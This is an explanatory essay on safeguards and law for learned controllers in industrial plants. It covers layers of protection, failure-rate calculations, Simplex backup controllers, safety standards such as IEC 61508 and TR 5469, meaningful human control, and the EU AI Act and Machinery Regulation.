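Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. But manual control can be less efficient. On one task at Yokkaichi, the learned controller uses 40% less steam than the operators did. If they took over for one hour in every eight and used as much steam as before, the saving would fall to 35%. They might also make mistakes that the controller would not.

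A simulator avoids both problems, and a simple one can be enough. In one study Bainbridge cites, pictures of a control panel were adequate for teaching people to recognise some kinds of fault. Trainees need a moving simulation to learn to recognise faults that show up only as changes over time, and a very realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. No simulator can include a fault nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

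The formaldehyde experiments tested displays more directly. One participant triggered an emergency shutdown while trying to close a window because both buttons were blue. Participants responded faster to the easiest fault with procedures on a screen than with procedures on paper, but the screen showed no clear advantage in the alarm flood. Bainbridge also suspected that people may learn less about a process if the display is so good that they never have to think about what it means.

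*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to training, procedures and design, the usual remedies for human error. These remedies can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. For instance, an alarm added after an accident gives operators one more to deal with the next time many go off at once.

The formaldehyde experiments did not test periods of manual control or regular drills, but a plant with several crews could test them fairly cheaply. Half the crews would control the process by hand for an hour each week while the others only supervised. After six months, all the crews would face the same unannounced fault on a simulator, and the company could compare how long each took to notice it, find the cause and bring the process back under control.

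## Safeguards that work without understanding the controller

Even a well-trained supervisor may be unable to act in time. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three orders to recover. During the third, a computer on the student's aircraft rolled the wings level, pulled up and ended the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

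*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce safeguards that don't depend on how the main controller works. The computer only had to predict that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, whatever the cause, so it could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network in the same way. Industrial plants also apply the principle that nobody has to understand the main controller fully if something simpler reliably stops it from causing serious harm.

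### Layers around a tank

Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a text for engineering students in Norway, describes a pressurised tank whose outlet valve closes unexpectedly about once a year. Fluid keeps flowing in, and the pressure could burst the tank. A plant with a learned main controller could have these layers of protection:

| Layer | What it does as the pressure rises | What it depends on |
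|---|---|---|
| Main controller | Reduces the inflow | Correct readings and a good control rule |
| Limit on commands | Stops the main controller from opening the inlet valve too far | A well-chosen limit |
| Backup controller | Takes over at a set boundary and lowers the pressure | Correct readings, a correct boundary and a working inlet valve |
| Interlock | Stops the feed pump above a set pressure | A sensor and, often, the plant's ordinary PLC |
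| Safety instrumented system | Closes a separate shutdown valve | Its own sensors, logic and valve |
| Relief valve | Releases fluid to a flare, which burns it | A spring and a clear outlet pipe |

If an interlock runs in the same PLC as the ordinary control program, one fault can disable both. A safety instrumented system avoids this by using separate equipment. A relief valve is simpler. A spring holds a disc shut, and the valve opens when the pressure pushes harder on the disc than the spring does, whatever the computers are doing.

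### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose a plant needs its safety instrumented system once in ten years, and the system fails one time in 1,000. The accident rate is then

demand rate × probability of failure = 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year,

or one accident in 10,000 years. If two layers are independent, their failure probabilities also multiply. Lundteigen's tank needs protection once a year. A safety instrumented system that fails one time in 100 and a relief valve that fails one time in 10 together reduce the accident rate to once in 1,000 years.

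In a layers of protection analysis, engineers repeat this calculation for every cause of an accident, add up the results and compare the total with the rate they consider tolerable. In one version of Lundteigen's example, the total is one accident in 833 years and the limit is one in 10,000 years. Adding a safety function that fails one time in 20 lowers the rate to one in 16,667 years.

In this analysis, engineers may assume that the ordinary control system prevents at most nine out of ten accidents, and they give it no credit if its own fault started the problem. An excellent AI controller therefore gets no more credit than a decent conventional one.

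The main controller still affects the accident rate because it affects the demand rate, which is how often the plant needs its safety system. If a learned controller saves steam by running the plant closer to its limits, the plant may need the safety system once a year instead of once every ten years. The accident rate would then rise from one in 10,000 years to one in 1,000 years, even though the safety system has not changed. A company can watch for this by counting how often the safety system acts.

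Staff also have to keep testing the safety equipment. Suppose a shutdown valve gets stuck once in 50 years on average, and staff test it once a year. A stuck valve goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the valve is out of action 1% of the time. If they test it only every two years, this doubles to 2%.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets one target range for dangerous failures of functions that a plant needs less than once a year, and another for functions that it needs more often or all the time.

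| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed often or constantly |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

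Many railway signalling functions have to meet safety integrity level (SIL) 4, which allows one dangerous failure in roughly 11,000 to 110,000 years of continuous operation. Some other industries consider that level unrealistic and don't use it. Higher levels also have stricter rules for design, programming and testing, because the calculated probabilities leave out some kinds of failure, including many design mistakes.

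### When one cause disables two channels

A common way to make a safety system more reliable is to install two channels, either of which can shut the plant down. If each fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But the same dirt may block both sensors, or the same technician may set both wrongly. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails and *β* is the share of its failures that also disable the other, then

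chance that both fail = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.05, this is 0.0005 + 0.00009, or about 6 in 10,000. The table covers other values of *β* for a plant that needs the system once in ten years.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 years |
| 5% | 6 in 10,000 | Once in 17,000 years |
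| 12% | 13 in 10,000 | Once in 7,800 years |
| 20% | 21 in 10,000 | Once in 4,800 years |

The higher values are realistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommended values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where a standard data handbook had used 5% to 7%. The installations differed a lot, and some had no shared failures for certain kinds of equipment, so a plant also needs to look at its own records.

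A third channel helps very little if the shared causes disable all three. With *β* at 5%, it reduces the chance of total failure only from 5.9 to 5.0 in 10,000. Using a different kind of device is usually better, particularly for learned components, because copies of the same neural network will make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A relief valve is even more independent, since it shares hardly any causes of failure with software.

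### Limits on commands

ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and safety, identifies two weaknesses of fixed limits on a learned controller's commands, such as a maximum valve opening. If the limit is too tight, the controller ends up behaving like the limiter, and the company gains nothing by using it. If the plant reacts slowly, a command within the limit can still lead to danger later. The report's full text is in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

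Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. For a car to be safe, it must be able to stop in the distance *d* that remains:

*v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*,

where *v* is its speed and *a* is how quickly it can slow down. With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at that speed needs about 125 metres. A useful limit on a learned controller therefore has to take account of the state of the machine as well as the size of the command.

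### A backup controller that takes over at a boundary

Since the 1990s, engineers have used the Simplex architecture, in which a backup controller can take over from the main one. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a design for process control. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. The safe controller has to take over while it can still prevent an accident, and engineers have to work out the switching rule separately for each use.

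The tank that feeds the distillation column holds 20 litres per centimetre of height. Suppose it overflows at 250 centimetres, and the column stops drawing liquid while 13 litres a second are flowing in. The inlet valve takes one minute to close, and the inflow falls steadily to zero during that time, so another 390 litres enter and raise the level by 19.5 centimetres. The backup controller must therefore start closing the valve before the level passes 230.5 centimetres. An engineer might choose 225 to allow for delays.

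This boundary is correct whatever the main controller does, so engineers don't have to recalculate it each time they retrain a neural network. But it does depend on the valve behaving as expected. If dirt makes the valve take two minutes to close, the level rises from 225 to 264 centimetres after the switch, and the tank overflows. A level sensor that reads 30 centimetres too low would have a similar effect.

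A cautious boundary also restricts the main controller, which can't use the top 25 centimetres of the tank. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces this kind of restriction for mobile robots. The system has several backup controllers and works out, as conditions change, which states each one can recover from. The more precisely it identifies these states, the more freedom it can give the main controller. The system maintained safety when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

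The backup controller usually has to be simple enough for engineers to prove it safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so the backup can be a neural network too. Engineers then have to trust the checking program instead of the backup. In a case study with groups of F-16s, the method prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

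### What the standards say about AI

In the 1980s many safety engineers objected to PLCs because they found electrical relays easier to understand and worried that a software fault could stay hidden for a long time. IEC 61508, first issued in 1998, gave them agreed methods for using software in safety systems.

AI is a harder case than a PLC program, which has an explicit specification. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Following the standard's development methods therefore does much less to rule out failures.

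Experts disagree about whether the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, permits AI. Lundteigen says it does not. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker, the standard recommends against AI above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. The relevant entry is about using AI to correct faults, so it was not written as a rule for every use of AI. In either reading, the restriction applies to safety functions and does not stop a company from using a learned controller for ordinary operation, as ENEOS does at Yokkaichi.

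*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI for tasks that need high integrity, such as detecting an obstacle on the track.

TR 5469 is more detailed. It divides AI technology into three classes:

- Class I can meet existing safety standards.
- Class II can meet them only with additional methods.
- Class III cannot meet them, and no known additional methods are sufficient.

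The report allows for Class I and II technology even in a safety function that makes its own decisions. For Class III, it finds no adequate method, even if engineers use the AI only during development, unless the AI is separated from the safety function well enough to have no influence on it.

A neural network that runs a plant may not qualify for this exception. Under TR 5469, the network indirectly affects safety if it changes how often the safety system has to act. It can do this even from a separate computer, so engineers also have to limit what it can do to the plant.

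TR 5469 also questions whether a human supervisor is always a good safeguard. In its example, a self-driving car slows down because of black ice. The driver can't see the ice, doesn't understand why the car slowed down, and takes over.

The report only offers guidance. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in development and will set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the specification will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI that helps design or verify safety functions. The third part, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a record from the Serbian standards body ISS.

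A third edition of IEC 61508 is also in preparation and is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes Class I software, and Class II software if it also meets TS 22440, but not Class III software. If the final text keeps this scope, the standard will offer a route to approval for some AI in safety functions, but not for the models that are hardest to verify.

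### Hazards outside the calculation

A safety function protects only against hazards that somebody has listed. Engineers usually draw up the list in workshops, where they ask what would happen if each flow, pressure or temperature were too high or too low. Suppose they list ten hazards and reduce each to one accident in 10,000 years, but overlook another that causes one every 200 years. They expect one accident in 1,000 years, but the true rate is one in 167. A learned controller may make such gaps more likely, because it can run the plant in ways that nobody in the workshop considered. The controller at Yokkaichi, for example, surprised experienced operators.

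Engineers also need to know where safe states end and unsafe ones begin. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes the switching rule as the main difficulty of the Simplex architecture, because it requires a clear line between the two. A tank has a pressure at which it may burst, but slow damage and poor quality often have no such threshold.

Shutting a machine off does not always make it safe. Closing a valve is often safe in a chemical plant, but a two-legged robot may fall on someone if its power is cut. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6% of its full heat just after shutdown, so its cooling has to keep running. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a learning-based method in which a robot stops by moving into the position with the least risk. This is sensible, but the safeguard must then keep the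 robot balanced and control its movement, so it is no longer much simpler than the machine it protects.

AI can also weaken the safety layer by helping to design it. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) see a role for AI assistants in finding conflicting assumptions, classifying equipment failures and converting safety requirements into machine-readable form. They expect AI to be used inside a safety function only in rare cases.

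Even an assistant can introduce a serious design fault. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has copied the wrong shutdown pressure into the requirements and nobody has noticed. The equipment itself fails one time in 1,000, so this possible error raises the overall chance of failure from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If the shutdown is needed once in ten years, the estimated accident rate rises from one in 10,000 years to one in about 900. If the same AI model also wrote the ordinary control program, it may have made the same mistake there. An engineer can reduce this risk by working out the shutdown pressure from the tank's own documents, without seeing the AI's answer.

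### Can a plant have too many safeguards?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems where the parts interact in ways nobody foresees and one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. He called these "normal accidents". Adding safety devices can make them more likely, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

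Safeguards have contributed to real accidents. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve opened correctly but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel made it look as if the valve had closed, because it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

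More safeguards also mean more false alarms. If each of two channels shuts a plant down by mistake once in ten years, the plant has a false shutdown about every five years. Each one interrupts production, and restarting a plant has its own risks. Lundteigen also notes that a new safety function can add unwanted complexity and that improving an existing one may be better.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that run complex, dangerous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that people there train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem can take charge, whatever their rank. Airline travel also became about five times safer between the 1980s and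 the early 2010s, while cockpits became much more automated.

This dispute is hard to settle with accident records. Perrow expected such accidents over decades, so a few years without one do not refute his theory, and an organisation can look highly reliable until its first disaster. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using close calls with American nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and found more support for Perrow's.

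Both theories support keeping the safety layer simple. Perrow worried about unforeseen interactions, and a device with few connections has fewer such interactions. The organisations the Berkeley group studied rely on people who know their equipment well enough to notice small signs of trouble. Nobody knows a large neural network that well, but a maintenance crew can know a shutdown valve that it tests every year.

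## What human oversight the law requires of industrial AI

A shutdown valve can keep a tank from bursting, but it does not determine who is responsible for what a learned controller does the rest of the time. The usual answer is that a human must stay in control, but someone who clicks "approve" all day may be in control in name only.

### When is human control meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person, somewhere between design and operation, who understands what it can do and accepts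 their own responsibility for its effects.

Suppose a learned controller proposes new set-points for a distillation column every 15 minutes, and an operator approves them. The controller is rewarded only for keeping the level steady and using little steam. The shift supervisor wants the pressure kept low while a maintenance crew works beside the column, but the controller has no input for this, so its proposals don't reflect it. The controller and operator together still meet the tracking condition if the operator knows about the crew and can change the set-point. They fail it if the operator doesn't know, or if the screen automatically accepts each proposal after 30 seconds while the operator is busy.

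To satisfy the tracing condition, the operator would need to know roughly where the controller is unreliable, and that the decision to refuse is theirs. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI knew the plant well but were apparently unsure of their authority. An engineer who chose the controller's limits could satisfy the condition instead.

Human approval of each decision is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. A backup controller that closes a valve at 225 centimetres acts without human approval, yet it does what its designers wanted, and that limit can be traced to the engineer who set it. By contrast, an operator who approves each proposal from 20 controllers gets 1,920 a day, or one every 45 seconds, and probably has little meaningful control over them.

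Lawmakers need a standard that an inspector can check, but neither condition in this account has a threshold. A company could write an engineer's name on a form and claim to satisfy the tracing condition.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things overseers must be able to do. The examples in the table are invented.

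| The overseer must be able to | At the distillation column |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The operator knows which raw materials the training covered, and gets a warning about any other |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes cases in which the controller was wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows what each proposal should do to the level and the steam use |
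| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The operator can change a set-point without asking anyone |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | One button returns the valves to ordinary PID control |

The understanding and the power to override that Article 14 requires correspond fairly well to tracing and tracking. But the article does not generally require a human in the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and that rule has exceptions for the police and border control. Other high-risk systems may act by themselves while a person watches.

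Article 14 also sets no standard for how well oversight has to work. Makers must "enable" overseers "as appropriate and proportionate", but no clause specifies how many faults an overseer should catch or how quickly. This makes it hard to test whether a system complies, which is the subject of *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

People can be aware of automation bias and still succumb to it. The experiments with wrong advice suggest that it matters whether people judge before or after they see the machine's answer, but Article 14 doesn't specify which should come first.

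The stop function puts the AI in a safe state by switching the controller off, but the operator then has to run the column by hand unless the valves return to PID control. Article 26 requires the company that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### Which controllers count as high-risk

An industrial AI system can become high-risk because of the product it belongs to. It must be a safety component of a product that certain EU safety laws cover, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, or be such a product itself, and the law in question must require an outside body to assess the product. (A manufacturer that may skip the outside assessment because it follows official standards doesn't escape the classification.)

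A system can also be high-risk because of its use. The Act's list includes safety components used to operate critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and to supply water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this category a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions at once.

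Most learned controllers now in use save energy, and their makers don't sell them as safety equipment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discuss a similar case, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Under the draft, improving efficiency is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if the appliance is designed so that an AI failure could cause a fire or explosion or release carbon monoxide. Failure includes wrong outputs, delays and gradual drift.

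By the same reasoning, a steam-saving controller would be a safety component if a bad set-point could burst the column. It probably would not be one if a separate shutdown system reliably prevented that, although the guidelines do not explain how much weight to give other safeguards. Better independent protection may therefore reduce what the law requires of the people who supervise the controller. This is reasonable up to a point, but it overlooks the possibility that a controller will run the plant closer to its limits and so rely on the shutdown system more often. The technical report TR 5469 does count this as an effect on safety.

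A chemical plant may fall outside both categories. It isn't on the list of critical infrastructure, and although its pressure vessels are products, a controller the owner installs years later may not count as a component of any of them.

### What changed in 2026

In June 2026 the Parliament approved an amendment to the Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The amendment (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) took effect on 27 July. It postpones the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply are late.

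| High-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products such as lifts and pressure equipment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems in machinery | 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. A controller installed in 2027 could therefore run for many years without having to meet Article 14. Retraining might count as a significant change, but the amendment does not mention it. The controller at Yokkaichi has had more than one version.

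Machinery has moved from Section A of the Act's first annex to Section B. The Act's requirements, including Articles 14 and 26, do not apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products. Pressure equipment stays in Section A, so Article 14 will apply directly to an AI system that predicts a dangerous rise in a vessel's pressure and shuts the process down. A system that stops a robot when a person comes near will come under the machinery rules instead.

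Under the new definition of "safety component", a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, convenience, quality control and the like no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission had interpreted the old definition in nearly the same way two months earlier. One difference is that the exception mentions health and safety but not property, so a factory optimiser that could wreck an unattended machine without hurting anyone may now fall outside the definition.

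The amendment also weakens a duty that applies to AI more generally. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### What the Machinery Regulation demands

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces an older machinery directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines with or without AI, but has special requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must:

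- keep the machine within its defined task and space of movement;
- allow people to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe;
- record data on safety-related decisions, if it includes safety software, and retain the data for a year.

No control system, whether it learns or not, may change its settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment, which must also consider how the machine is meant to evolve after its sale. An outside body must assess any self-evolving component that uses machine learning and performs a safety function.

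Some of these requirements go further than Article 14. Designers should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which Bainbridge thought people could not do. A self-evolving machine should also communicate what it is going to do and why in a way its operators can understand. Most machines need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, but only as a backup to other safeguards. A machine does not need one if stopping would not reduce the risk.

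The Regulation's definitions do not cover the term "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the term includes a network that engineers train once and then freeze, as they might for a forklift's camera. If it doesn't, only the general rules apply to that network, such as the rule that errors in control logic must not lead to dangerous situations.

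The Commission must now add the missing AI requirements by a delegated act, which lets it fill in or change parts of a law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also cover quality management, logging, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

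The delegated act does not have to reflect Article 26. The manufacturer will have to make a machine that people can oversee, but these rules do not oblige the factory owner to assign someone competent to oversee it. They leave that to general workplace safety law.

### Double regulation, or a gap?

Manufacturers complained that they would have to satisfy two laws for one machine. The legal summary in Mondaq calls overlapping obligations a recurring concern of industry, and the amendment itself says that overlaps might occur. The two laws define "safety component" differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, the term covers only parts sold separately, so braking software built into a forklift would be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. The minimum periods for keeping records also differ, with six months in the AI Act and a year for records of safety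 decisions in the Machinery Regulation.

The European Trade Union Confederation argues in Social Europe that the AI Act already let companies combine the paperwork, and that moving machinery out of the Act leaves workers in a "two-year limbo". It imagines a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

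The Confederation is right that the Act already allowed combined documentation. Its point about the two-year gap is weaker, because the postponed rules would not have applied to machinery before August 2028 even if it had stayed in Section A. The move therefore causes no delay if the Commission meets its deadline. The forklift's braking system remains a safety component under the new definition because its purpose is to prevent harm. If it counts as self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation will require a record of its decisions from January 2027.

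That record would be of little use to the driver, however, because it serves only to prove to the authorities that the machine complies. The Confederation's strongest point is that nobody yet knows how fully the delegated act will reproduce the AI Act's safeguards. If the delegated act is late or incomplete, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards voluntarily, but the law will not require them to provide the missing safeguards.

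### Advice and law outside Europe

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from several countries, including the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany, published joint, non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance is mainly for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, whereas Article 14 is addressed to the makers of AI systems.

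The agencies advise owners to understand the risks of AI, to ask whether they need it for a given task, to set up governance and testing, and to build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They advise strongly against letting language models make safety decisions in a plant. They also warn that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, a problem Article 14 does not mention.

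One of their technical suggestions is that the plant send data to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the control network. An intruder who took over the AI could then give bad advice but could not move a valve directly. This arrangement suits an advisory system like Evonik's much better than a controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which has to send commands to the plant.

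Japan's AI law of 2025 promotes research and use and, unlike the EU's, has no high-risk category and sets no fines. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate serious cases and give advice. Ordinary safety laws still apply to chemical plants. The learned controller at Yokkaichi had already been running for three years by 2025, so no AI law made ENEOS limit it to recommendations for six months or keep the emergency shutdown separate. This shows that a careful company can introduce such a controller without a law like Article 14, but it is little evidence of what a careless company would do.

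### Software that designs the machine

The European rules cover AI inside a machine much more fully than AI that designs one. Under the AI Act, a safety component must be part of a product or of another AI system. Software that lays out a chip, shapes a bracket or writes a control program is not part of what it produces. The Act's list of high-risk uses also omits engineering design. The Act places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, but these do not require anyone to review what a model designs.

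The Machinery Regulation sets requirements for "the design and construction of machinery", but they apply to the machine, not to the tool used to design it. The regulation covers software that is, for instance, part of a machine or a safety component. The company that sells a machine under its own name is responsible for it, whether a person or a computer designed it.

Suppose a language model writes the interlock that keeps acid out of a full reactor. The finished interlock is ordinary fixed logic, so it probably isn't an AI system in the legal sense, and Article 14 does not apply. If the interlock belongs to a machine, the manufacturer must ensure that errors in its logic cannot cause danger, but neither law requires a person to have read that logic.

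Regulators have good reason to judge the product and ignore the tool that designed it. Engineers can test a bracket or an antenna without knowing how software arrived at its shape, and a rule about design tools would soon be out of date. The argument is weaker for control programs, because a test can miss a requirement that the designer misunderstood. The Machinery Regulation relies on the manufacturer's risk assessment to find such mistakes, but it does not forbid using AI for the assessment. A manufacturer could have the same model write both the interlock program and the first draft of the risk assessment, and both could contain the same misreading.
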